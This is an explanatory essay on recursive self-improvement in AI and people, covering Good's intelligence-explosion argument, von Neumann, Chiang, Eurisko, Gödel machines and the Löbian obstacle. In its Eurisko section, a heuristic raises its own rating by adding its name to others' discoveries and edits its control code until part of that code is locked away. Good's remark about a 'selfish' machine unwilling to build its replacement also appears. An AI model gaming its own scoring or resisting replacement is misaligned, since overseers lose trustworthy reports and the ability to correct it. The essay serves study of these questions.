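# Whether AI systems can recursively improve themselves, and whether humans can

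## What is recursive self-improvement, and what is in dispute?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each improvement to a system also makes the system better at producing the next one. The phrase mostly refers to the idea that an artificial intelligence (AI) system could design a better AI system, which could then design a better one still. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes this as an old and abstract idea that has become plausible only recently, now that the leading systems can program, do mathematics, use tools and work coherently for long stretches. The idea also applies to people. A student who learns how to study will learn the next subject faster, and a civilisation with writing or computers is better equipped to make further inventions.

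Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, counts a system as recursively self-improving only if it "gets better at getting better". A computer with extra memory chips runs faster but is no better at improving itself, whereas one that engineered a faster kind of memory would meet this requirement.

### How developers make an AI system

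Most current AI systems are built around a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers write code that sets the weights automatically. The code runs data (text, images, computer programs) through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating these steps an enormous number of times. This process is called training, the amount of calculation available for it is called compute, and the resulting network is called a model.

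A further round of training usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the version behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, in which training makes similar text more likely when an attempt reaches an answer that a program can check. Whatever does the scoring is called the evaluator. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the word for anything that turns a piece of work into a signal of its quality, whether a proof checker, software tests, another model or a person.

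A model on its own only answers when prompted. Developers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with a scaffold of ordinary code, prompts, tools and memory. The agent acts, observes the result and acts again until the job ends. Both people and the agent can read and edit the scaffold.

An AI can take part in nearly every step of this process. According to Pickering (2026), in *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, models already help generate and filter training data, write and debug training code, look for weaknesses in other models, and transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller one. Their work can directly affect the next model. The press article *What does "recursive self-improvement" mean for the technology?* reports that AI-discovered changes saved 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power and sped up the training of Gemini, its main language model, by 1%.

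Pickering classes all this as assistance rather than self-improvement, because people still choose the objectives and check the data from outside. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor "fully autonomously". Such a system would have to take over the research (deciding which experiments to run, how to interpret the results and what to try next) as well as the engineering. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had not reached that point when it published the essay in June 2026. Yet a training run that finishes 1% sooner does help in developing the next model, so there is some feedback, although it is small and still depends on people.

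### Good's argument

The classic case for taking such a loop seriously comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, dates Good's first version to 1959. In a later one, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of "the baby Newton", educating it, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger and cheaper machine. The version that everyone quotes is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which gave the outcome its name, an intelligence explosion. Set out in steps, with the unstated ones filled in, it runs:

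1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. (Contested.)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. (Seldom contested.)
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design a machine better than itself. (Contested.)
4. The better machine would also be a better designer, and so would each of its successors. (Contested.)
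5. The gains would come quickly and would stay large. (Contested.)
6. Machine intelligence would therefore explode and leave human intelligence far behind. (The conclusion.)

Good asserted the fourth and fifth steps with the single word "unquestionably". The argument also has an earlier gap. If people can design an ultraintelligent machine that is a better designer than they are, it can presumably design its own equal, but it can design its superior only if a better design exists and the machine is able to find it. According to Yampolskiy, the field's fundamental open problem is whether any system can deliberately invent a more capable one.

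What Good meant by an explosion was fairly modest. In a note to the 1962 chapter he glossed "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which implies neither infinite speed nor infinite intelligence. (His timing was less modest. He guessed 1978.)

### Four claims

People who accept or reject recursive self-improvement often mean different things by it. They may be claiming or denying that a single step of improvement is possible, that steps can be chained, that the chain accelerates, or that it has no limit. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. Yampolskiy gives the example of a developer who takes a program that makes other programs faster and runs it on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain. In this case steps can be chained, but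 the chain doesn't accelerate and it has a limit.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, comes closest among the well-known sceptics to denying the single step. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his observation that, of the billions of human brains that have existed, none has designed an intelligence in its lifetime. This observation is about individual minds working alone. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces a summary of Chollet's essay, which describes civilisation as a system that is "already self-improving, and has been for a long time". He therefore accepts the chain at the scale of a whole society but rejects the explosion. His observation about brains also has limited force against AI, since an AI system set to work on its successor starts with the code, data and published research that people have already accumulated.

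Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", answered Chollet in 2017 on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued, among other things, that the loop is only one way for ability to rise rapidly. Go-playing programs had just improved very fast without anything he would call recursive self-improvement.

Doubts about chaining tend to concern what happens when people are no longer involved. Chen and colleagues report an argument by Hector Zenil that a system training on its own output degenerates if the share of information from outside falls to zero. Jang's *Underdetermination at the frontier* quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as saying that it "remains to be seen" whether the self-improvement loop can close without a human in it.

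Most of the philosophical argument is about acceleration. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises Yudkowsky's 2008 position that a process capable of improving other processes should either "flatline, or FOOM" (his word for an explosion) when turned on itself. He thought progress at a human pace was very unlikely. Phil Goetz objected in the comments on the blog Overcoming Bias that someone who keeps studying the same subject gets logarithmic returns, so each equal gain takes several times as much study as the last. The philosopher David Chalmers defended the intermediate assumption that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. Cunningham (2026) quotes this assumption in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, among some two dozen rival formulations.

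In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) rejects only the acceleration, because he doubts that growth would stay fast for long enough to produce an intelligence explosion. For the sake of argument, he grants that machines will soon reach human intelligence, which earlier critics such as Hubert Dreyfus denied, and that "general intelligence" is a coherent notion, which others doubted. He says his reasons do not make an explosion physically impossible, but put the burden of proof on its defenders.

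Hardly any arguments about recursive self-improvement depend on its having no limit. Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the idea, wrote in a passage Cunningham quotes that the process "might continue long enough" to produce an explosion, which is compatible with its stopping later. Chen and colleagues insist that "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" are different claims. Yampolskiy blurs them when he describes true recursive self-improvement as escaping diminishing returns, though he leaves open whether the number of improvements could be infinite. Proof that a limit exists would not refute Good's conclusion unless the limit were low. Good had considered a low limit, at which machines would be fantastically useful for retrieving information but "uninspired by gifted human standards", but he expected machines to surpass it.

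### What an improvement can change

Improvements also differ in depth. A system can gain knowledge, adopt better methods, acquire a better mechanism for learning, or run on better hardware, which for a person means a different brain. The error notebook and most of the machine examples below come from the survey by Chen and colleagues.

| What changes | In a machine | In a person |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A model trains on its own worked solutions after a checker has accepted them | A student learns the vocabulary of a new language |
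| Methods | An agent rewrites the prompts and tools in its scaffold | The student starts an error notebook and revisits old mistakes on a schedule |
| Learning mechanism | An AI system discovers a new algorithm for training language models | A drug (hypothetical) changes how readily practice strengthens the connections between brain cells |
| Hardware or brain | AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better programs, simplifies the circuits of an AI chip | Gene editing (hypothetical) changes how a child's brain grows |

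It is easy to confuse a change in what a system knows with a change in how it learns. When Yudkowsky described human brains as constant, a reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that people who are born blind and read braille come to devote more of the brain to their fingers. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant that the rules of adaptation were constant, however much the connections changed. On this view, learning braille adds knowledge without changing the learning mechanism. Similarly, training a neural network may change every weight without changing the training algorithm.

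A change to the learning mechanism or the brain affects everything learned afterwards, but such changes would come slowly in people. Good thought that if machines reached a limit, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in "specially bred men and women". Yudkowsky, asked about rewriting the genes that build the brain, agreed that a much cleverer generation would transform society, but he did not think it would produce an intelligence explosion, partly because each round of improvement would take eighteen years.

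### What counts as the "self"

The "self" in recursive self-improvement could mean at least three things: a program that edits its own code, a model that trains a successor, or a laboratory in which people and machines together build the next model. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, calls self-improvement "hard" when an AI rebuilds itself and keeps its memories and goals, and "easy" when AI researchers replace human ones and develop other, better AIs. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, would reserve the term for a system that understands its own workings and edits them directly. An AI that trains a successor whose workings it doesn't understand may notice that its working memory is too small without knowing how to enlarge it. Cunningham quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic on a looser, "prosaic" version, in which the productivity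 of the laboratories themselves compounds.

Salvaggio objects that this looseness hides the difficulty. What counts as part of the system affects what the system appears able to do. Something has to generate the signal that distinguishes better from worse, and change it when it stops being useful. He argues that a model cannot currently supply equally good signals for every layer of its own architecture. Agents that are all copies of one model also lack the variety that a productive loop needs. Without outside correction, they would amplify their own output, like a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker.

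The usual reply is that the feedback matters more than the identity of the thing improved. Good wrote in 1962 that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. A commenter on Overcoming Bias suggested picturing an AI that uses itself as the template for designing the next AI, since each version is in many ways a new entity and editing in place adds nothing to the argument. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, quoted in Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, describe the essential point in terms of function, saying that the machine "improves the intelligence that does the improving". On this view, a loop is recursive whenever one round produces a better designer for the next, whoever or whatever that designer is.

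That settles the question of identity, except that, as Good noticed, a "selfish" machine might not wish to design its own replacement. Salvaggio's point about boundaries remains unanswered. If the "self" is the whole laboratory, it includes the people who choose the problems and judge the results. Faster progress there is evidence that the laboratory improves itself, but much weaker evidence that the models would keep improving without those people.

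### Fixed and changing evaluators

Chen and colleagues also divide the field by the source of the signal. In what they call bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, as when an agent rewrites a program to run faster and the same tests check every version. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also modifies the criteria or the process it uses to improve, so no fixed standard remains. The difference is like that between a student who works towards a set examination and one who also writes the examination. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers study the bounded kind, usually with people auditing the outcome.

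A fixed evaluator makes progress measurable because every version faces the same test. But it can also lead to what the survey calls frame lock-in, where a loop is stable and its scores accurate, but its objective is no longer worth pursuing. Letting the system revise the evaluator can avoid this, but then scores from different rounds are no longer comparable. And when the same model does the work and grades it, its errors affect both. Chen and colleagues cite a study of self-rewarding models in which training favoured the mistakes the model was most confident about.

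Their terminology is narrower than the ordinary definition, under which a loop with a fixed evaluator can be recursive if the system being improved also does the improving. Yampolskiy's self-optimising program is an example, as long as it keeps making gains. An evaluator can also change without the system controlling it. For example, when models begin to score near the maximum on a test, people write a harder one.

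## Can a machine make a machine more capable than itself?

Good's argument depends on a machine designing one more capable than itself. Many people suspect this is impossible, because a maker has to contain everything that goes into its product. A factory that produces lathes holds both the plans for a lathe and the equipment to carry them out, so the factory is more complicated than the lathe. If this is true of every machine and what it builds, each generation of machine-built machines will be simpler than the last.

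The mathematician John von Neumann examined this suspicion in five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. An outline of the fifth lecture, included in his posthumous book *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), lists the "surmise" that complication is degenerative, meaning that it declines when one machine builds another. He then described a machine for which the surmise is false.

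### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Most machines make things unlike themselves. The computers of von Neumann's day, for example, only punched marks on a tape. He wanted a machine that could make another machine, so he imagined one floating in a container with a practically unlimited supply of simple parts, which it could pick up and join together. The parts had to be simpler than a living organism, which would already do everything that needed explaining, but larger than atoms, which would turn the question into one about physics.

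The machine has a constructor, which reads coded instructions and builds whatever they describe, a copier, which duplicates any set of instructions, and a controller, which runs the other two in turn. To reproduce, it needs a tape that describes all three components. It then goes through these steps:

1. The constructor reads the tape and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
2. The copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it.
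3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine, which can now repeat the process.

*From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of such machines, explains that using the tape in two ways avoids an infinite regress. A machine that carried a complete description of itself would seem to need a description of the description, and so on. Von Neumann's tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier just reproduces the marks on it.

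The same design can produce offspring more complex than the parent. If the tape also describes a fourth component that the parent lacks, such as a calculator, the constructor will build it along with everything else, and the copier will pass on the longer instructions. An accidental change to the tape can have the same effect. The lecture outline compares the process to genetics and mutation.

Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* describes this threshold as the minimum complexity needed for evolution by natural selection. Self-copying alone requires much less complexity, and von Neumann considered it trivial because crystals do it without ever becoming more complex.

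This refutes the factory argument, but only as an argument about building. The parent could build a calculator because its tape already described one, and something had to write that description. To make a more capable machine without help, a machine must also come up with the better design.

### Makers that lack the ability they create

Evolution produced human intelligence without any intelligence or forethought of its own. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses this to argue that people can build human-level AI, and should be able to do it much faster because they have some forethought. The example is an even stronger argument against the narrower claim that a maker must be more capable than what it makes, because a single counterexample refutes that claim.

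The evolutionary argument is weaker as a guide to how hard the job is. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years and may also have been extraordinarily lucky. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligent observers will always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, however rarely it succeeds elsewhere. In a reply to his critics, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers conceded enough of this to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rely mainly on the possibility of simulating a human brain in detail. But he agreed with Shulman and Bostrom that the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses is some evidence that evolution's success was not only luck.

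Programmers regularly lose to the chess programs they write, and in 1997 a program beat the world champion. Its programmers could build it without being great players because they needed only a procedure for searching through moves and scoring positions, which a computer could carry out on a scale that no person could. Later programs learned by playing against themselves. But playing better chess than its author doesn't make a program better at writing chess programs, and recursive self-improvement requires a system that is better than its maker at building such systems.

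### Chalmers's extendible method

Chalmers's main argument for going beyond human intelligence concerns the method by which people first reach it. He calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. The argument runs:

1. If people build a human-level AI, they will do so by an extendible method. (Contested.)
2. If the method is extendible, people will soon be able to extend it. (True by definition.)
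3. Extending it will produce an AI more intelligent than any person. (True by definition.)
4. Unless something prevents it, a human-level AI will therefore soon lead to a more-than-human one. (The conclusion.)

The argument depends on its first premise, and Chalmers gives two examples of methods that may not satisfy it. Biological reproduction reliably creates human-level intelligence, but people can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Brain simulation is also limited, because making a simulation more accurate eventually produces only a better copy of the same mind. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution seem to satisfy the premise, because people can keep improving the program, the learning algorithm or the selection process. Current AI systems are built with machine learning, so this part of the argument has held up well.

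The premise could fail if human intelligence were at or near the highest possible level, if it were at a local peak with no easy path to anything higher, or if people could create intelligence only up to their own level. Chalmers finds these possibilities implausible because evolution had no reason to stop close to a maximum. That seems right, but it is a judgement about probability, not a proof.

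Drew McDermott, one of Chalmers's critics, objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that this step needs only a small extension, from human level to slightly above it. Selmer Bringsjord's objection was closer to a formal version of the original suspicion. He argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that computes things no ordinary computer can. Chalmers answered that it doesn't need to. If ordinary computation can produce human minds, it can produce the whole range of minds from mice to Einstein, and nothing suggests that Einstein's is the most intelligent mind it can produce.

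McDermott's point has more force against a long chain, which requires Chalmers's assumption that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence. A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences showed how much the argument depends on this assumption by replacing Good's machine with a "superteacher", who surpasses all existing teachers and can therefore train even better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers suggested that ordinary teacher training may not extend that far, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The two arguments have the same form, so a defender of Good has to show that designing AI differs from teaching in these respects.

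### Chiang's compilers

In his New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued against the idea of programs designing ever better versions of themselves "without end", as Olsen puts it in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. Among other analogies, Chiang uses a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into the machine code a processor runs. Since a compiler is also a program, it can translate its own source code.

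CompilerZero runs slowly and produces slow programs. A programmer thinks of a better way to translate code, writes the source code for a new compiler that uses it, and has CompilerZero translate that source code. The result, CompilerOne, produces fast programs because it follows the programmer's new method, but it runs slowly because CompilerZero produced its machine code.

The programmer now gives CompilerOne its own source code. CompilerOne translates it into fast machine code, producing CompilerTwo, which both runs fast and produces fast programs. The program has improved itself. But if CompilerTwo translates the same source code, the output is CompilerTwo again, so the improvement stops there.

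In mathematics, a fixed point is a value that a process returns unchanged, as 1 is when squared. CompilerTwo is a fixed point because its output and its speed, the two things that could improve, have both done so. The quality of a compiler's output depends on the ideas in its source code, and its speed depends on which compiler translated it. The first translation produced a compiler that used the programmer's idea, and the second applied the idea to the compiler itself. Further translations would add nothing, since the source code still contains only that one idea. Yampolskiy's self-optimising program stops improving for much the same reason.

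If an AI rewrites the source code to use a better method of translation, the next two passes will lead to a new and better fixed point, and another improvement to the method would move the point again. A compiler cannot do this because it cannot propose a new method or test whether one method is better than another. An AI agent with a set of speed tests can do both. The AI-discovered changes that sped up Gemini's training were of this kind.

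So the example refutes the idea that a program can improve forever just by applying itself to itself, but leaves open whether a program could keep finding improvements, which depends on how good it is at finding them. Chiang doubted that too. He imagined an AI equal to an average programmer running a hundred times faster for a year, and compared this to locking a person in a room for a century with one programming task. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* quotes this passage and objects that the comparison relies too much on what people are like. People can't attach a second brain to their own, but developers can give a neural network more compute, and it will often improve without anyone understanding why.

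That is a fair objection to the picture of a lone programmer, although someone outside has to supply the extra compute. The objection also doesn't settle how long a program that searches for new ideas will keep finding them. Researchers had some evidence about this long before language models existed.

### Eurisko

In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote AM, a program that looked for interesting concepts in mathematics. It stored definitions as short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp and made new ones by altering and combining old ones. Rules of thumb, or heuristics, guided it towards promising changes. AM did well at first and then stalled, apparently because it couldn't discover new heuristics for the fields it had opened up, according to Lenat and Brown in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*.

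Lenat's next program, Eurisko, was supposed to fix this by treating heuristics as one more subject to explore. Lenat (1983) reports in *EURISKO* that his early attempts went badly because small changes to a page-long heuristic nearly always gave nonsense, whereas small changes to a short mathematical definition often gave another meaningful definition. He made progress by breaking each heuristic into many small labelled pieces, until the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three. Eurisko could then apply its heuristics to one another.

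In one case, Eurisko loosened a rule by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was useful no more often, so Eurisko deleted it and wrote a rule against that kind of change. This is a small but real example of a program improving its own method of making improvements.

Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game in which each player had a budget of a trillion credits to design a fleet of spaceships, under rules that ran to over a hundred pages. Eurisko simulated battles between fleets, looked for differences between winners and losers, and turned these into new design rules. Most human entrants brought about 20 huge ships, which the game's designers had also calculated was best. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with large numbers of small weapons. It won the national tournament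 in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, won again with a new fleet in 1982. Nobody connected with the program had played the game or seen it played before the first tournament.

Eurisko did this with Lenat's help. Over about 1,300 hours of computing, he checked the results roughly every 12 hours, removing heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and wrote that "neither party could have won alone". He also let Eurisko modify the code that controlled its own operation, and reported that this "has always resulted in bugs". One heuristic rose to nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Lenat eventually had to put a small part of the code where Eurisko couldn't change it.

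The paper is optimistic about what would come next, but the progress did not continue. Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) names AM and Eurisko as the programs that came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted before they, too, stopped making progress. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) notes that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed AM. The exact reason is uncertain. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies that would explain its successes and failures.

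Lenat's own account is plausible. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, a shrinking share of the changes were useful. He compared large programs to structures in unstable equilibrium, where almost any random change causes an error. A language model that can read a program and suggest a sensible change has a large advantage over Eurisko here, so the failure of the early programs is weak evidence about current ones. Still, a search can succeed many times and then stop because the structures it has built have become too complex for its methods to improve.

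### Hall's question about universal learners

John Storrs Hall asked whether every self-improving program must end this way. He drew an analogy with the theory of computation, in which a fairly simple machine can be universal, meaning that it can compute anything any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Hall wondered whether learning has a similar threshold, above which a program can improve itself without limit. Reaching human level wouldn't settle the question, because people and the AIs they build might be able to produce only their equals. Making a program faster wouldn't settle it either, because the program may only reach the same limit sooner.

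Many researchers thought that no such level existed and called the belief in one the "bootstrap fallacy". Several decades of failed programs supported their view. Programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside a predefined area, and the general ones "learned" only when people programmed them. Animals seemed to support this view too, since chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build an artificial chimpanzee. There was also a theoretical argument. To learn quickly, a system needs strong assumptions about what it is likely to find, but these prevent it from learning things that don't fit them. A learner without them would be too slow to be useful.

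Hall replied that evolution also searches for new structures and adds to them, so by the same argument it should have stopped at single-celled life. Since it didn't, he reasoned, there must be some way to keep a search manageable as its products grow more complex. He found the scientific community a more persuasive example. Individual scientists forget, grow old and become attached to their assumptions, but a community contains people with different assumptions and can abandon a theory that has stopped working. He could see no upper bound on what such a community might learn. If people could build one machine with the abilities of a scientist, they could build a community of them, so he concluded that universality was possible.

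On this account a single clever program is not enough, so Hall expected any rapid takeoff to be slower. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", which turned out to be a poor guess. His case for universality has a gap too, because science has existed for only a few centuries and could still reach a final limit, even though it has not yet.

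Of the four claims, these arguments establish only the one about a single step. No general principle prevents a maker from producing something more capable than itself, and Eurisko's rule about "and" and "or" shows that even a crude program can slightly improve how it searches. These arguments support chaining only if each round supplies an idea the previous one lacked. Chiang's compiler never does this, and Eurisko did it for a while with Lenat's help. The arguments give no independent reason to expect acceleration, which depends on Chalmers's assumption about proportionate gains. Only Hall argues that the chain might have no limit, extrapolating from the history of science.

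## Must a system understand or verify itself before it can improve itself?

Machines can build things more capable than themselves, but perhaps only if they first understand their own workings. The physicist Emerson Pugh remarked around 1938 that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, "we would be so simple that we couldn't", which suggests that no mind can meet this condition. O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced the line to a 1977 book by Pugh's son, George Edgin Pugh, who used it as a chapter epigraph.

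Chiang supported the remark with the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*. An article on the Lifeboat Foundation website notes that the worm has fewer than a thousand cells, only 302 of which are neurons. Biologists have mapped the connections among these neurons but still cannot fully explain the worm's behavior, so people seem unlikely to explain the tens of billions of neurons in their own brains. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy gives the example of a squirrel, which cannot understand how its own brain works. He adds that self-understanding may take exponentially more intelligence as a system grows more complex, so a system that initially understands itself could lose that ability by improving.

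Improvement doesn't require understanding. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing that genes exist, and evolution, which involves no understanding, produced the human brain. Likewise, people can train a neural network without knowing what any particular weight does. Understanding does make improvements easier to find. Eurisko's changes to long pieces of code nearly always failed because it chose them almost at random, so a system with even a partial understanding of itself should improve faster than one that guesses.

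Yampolskiy also describes a regress in which a system that modelled itself completely would need all its memory for the model, and would have to model any memory it added to record the result. This is a good argument against running a complete simulation of oneself, but it doesn't rule out having a complete description, which von Neumann's machine carries on its tape. And a program trying to speed up one subroutine needs to model only that subroutine.

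His informal proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible is less convincing. He argues that if a program can rewrite itself into one that solves a problem, the rewriting can be counted as part of its solution, so the original program could already solve the problem. This shows only that "can solve" may mean either that the program can solve the problem as it is now or that it could do so after changing, as a newborn could eventually learn calculus.

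### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Wheat breeding, evolution and training all need a way to tell better from worse, and the strictest is proof. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

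The machine needs a precise definition of "beneficial", which its utility function supplies. A typical one is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(end)]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and E stands for the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. Time that the machine spends searching for proofs is time it could have spent earning rewards, so the function takes the cost of thinking into account. The machine then works as follows:

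1. A programmer gives it axioms that describe its hardware, its rewards, whatever is known about its environment, its utility function and its own initial code.
2. One part of the code, the problem solver, gets on with the machine's ordinary work. Another part, the proof searcher, runs short programs that generate proofs.
3. The proof searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof of one particular statement, that switching to the replacement now gives higher utility than keeping the current code and continuing to search.
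4. When it finds such a pair, a simple routine checks that the proof still applies at the current moment and hands control to the replacement. The replacement can rewrite everything, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem states that every rewrite the machine makes is better than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative. This is because the statement in step 3 compares the replacement with continuing to search, and the value of continuing includes anything the search would find later. If waiting would be better, the machine cannot prove that it should switch.

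The theorem guarantees only that any replacement the machine switches to is better than whatever this proof searcher would otherwise have found. The machine may never switch, and the replacement may not be the best possible program. Schmidhuber acknowledges that even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove. He states the theorem for consistent axioms, but the axioms also have to be true, because consistent axioms that described the hardware wrongly could still lead to a harmful rewrite with a valid proof.

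Speed is also a problem. The proof searcher divides its time among all possible proof-generating programs and gives shorter ones a larger share. Schmidhuber proves that this takes at most a constant factor longer than running only the best one. But for a program 100 bits long, the constant is about 2^100, or roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros. He hoped that the machine would find ways to speed up its own search, but it has to find the first speedup at the original speed.

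Some proofs ought to be easy. His example is doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, which should obviously save more time than the change takes. But a faster proof searcher is useful only if the rewrites it proves beneficial really are beneficial. To establish that, the machine has to prove something about the reliability of its own proofs.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem

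Let T be a formal system (a set of axioms and rules of inference) that can express ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. Gödel showed how to translate statements about proofs into statements about numbers, so T can express facts about what T proves. The notation □P stands for the statement "T proves P", and ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that no consistent formal system can prove its own consistency if a computer program can list its axioms and it includes enough arithmetic. In symbols, if T is such a system, T does not prove ¬□⊥.

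Löb's theorem, from 1955, is that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. The statement □P → P means "if T proves P, then P is true", which sounds like something that any sensible system would accept about itself. According to the theorem, T can prove it only for statements that T proves anyway. The argument is short:

1. Using Gödel's method, construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then P", or □S → P.
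2. If T proves S, then T also proves □S, because it can check the proof. From S and □S it gets P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □S → □P.
3. Now assume that T proves □P → P. Combining this with step 2, T proves □S → P.
4. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so T has proved S.
5. T can therefore prove □S, and from step 3 it gets P.

Gödel's theorem is the special case in which P is a contradiction, ⊥. If T could prove its own consistency, written □⊥ → ⊥, it would also prove ⊥.

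### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of agents very much like themselves, so that the pattern repeats across generations like tiles on a floor. They found that Löb's theorem makes it hard for an agent to prove its successor safe.

The agent can't check each of its successor's actions in advance, because a useful successor will do things the agent didn't think of. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* compares the agent to the builders of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997. They could not work out its moves in advance, but they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe that it would aim to win and play well. An agent similarly has to rely on general facts about how its successor chooses actions.

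Suppose an agent controls the gates of a reservoir and changes a gate setting only when T proves that the new setting won't cause a flood. An engineer offers to replace it with a successor that follows exactly the same rule but finds proofs ten times as fast. The agent will approve the successor only if T proves that the successor is safe. Write Safe(b) for "setting b won't cause a flood". The agent's reasoning goes like this:

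1. It reads the successor's code and proves that if the successor chooses setting b, then □Safe(b).
2. It wants to conclude that if the successor chooses b, then Safe(b).
3. To get from one to the other it needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b), for every setting that the successor might choose.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for those settings that T can already prove safe.

The agent can trust a faster successor on settings the agent has already checked, but the successor is meant to find settings the agent hasn't had time to check. Suppose one setting opens every gate at once, and T proves that this would flood the valley. If T also proved that the setting is safe if T proves it safe, then T could prove that it never proves the setting safe. An inconsistent system proves everything, so T would have proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T can do this only if it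 is inconsistent, in which case it would prove every setting safe, including this one.

An agent that trusted any successor using its own proof system would have to accept, for every statement P, that if P is provable then P is true (□P → P). It could then use Löb's theorem to prove every statement. Yet the successor in the example follows the same rule and uses the same axioms as the agent. For the same reason, the agent cannot approve an exact copy of itself, or even its own decisions tomorrow, unless it can work out those decisions in advance. Capping the length of proofs does not by itself remove the problem, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited time and memory.

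### Ways around the obstacle

An agent can prove that a proof system weaker than its own is reliable. Start with a system T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, but an agent using T₀ cannot approve any successor. A programmer could allow a very long chain by starting from the millionth system. Losing an axiom at each step would matter little in practice, since few engineering questions depend on such axioms. But someone has to fix the length of the chain at the start, and every generation accepts fewer proofs than its parent, which is odd for a process of improvement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but thought that they had only partly solved the underlying puzzle.

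An agent can also trust its later self too much. Yampolskiy describes a "procrastination paradox", in which an agent can make a useful change either now or later. If it is sure its later self will make the change, it loses nothing by waiting. But its later self can reason the same way, so the change may never happen.

Another response is to give up certainty. An agent can consider its proof system 99.9% likely to be reliable without claiming to have proved that it is, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) built on this observation by studying when agents that follow updateless decision theory would prefer to modify themselves. This theory recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance.

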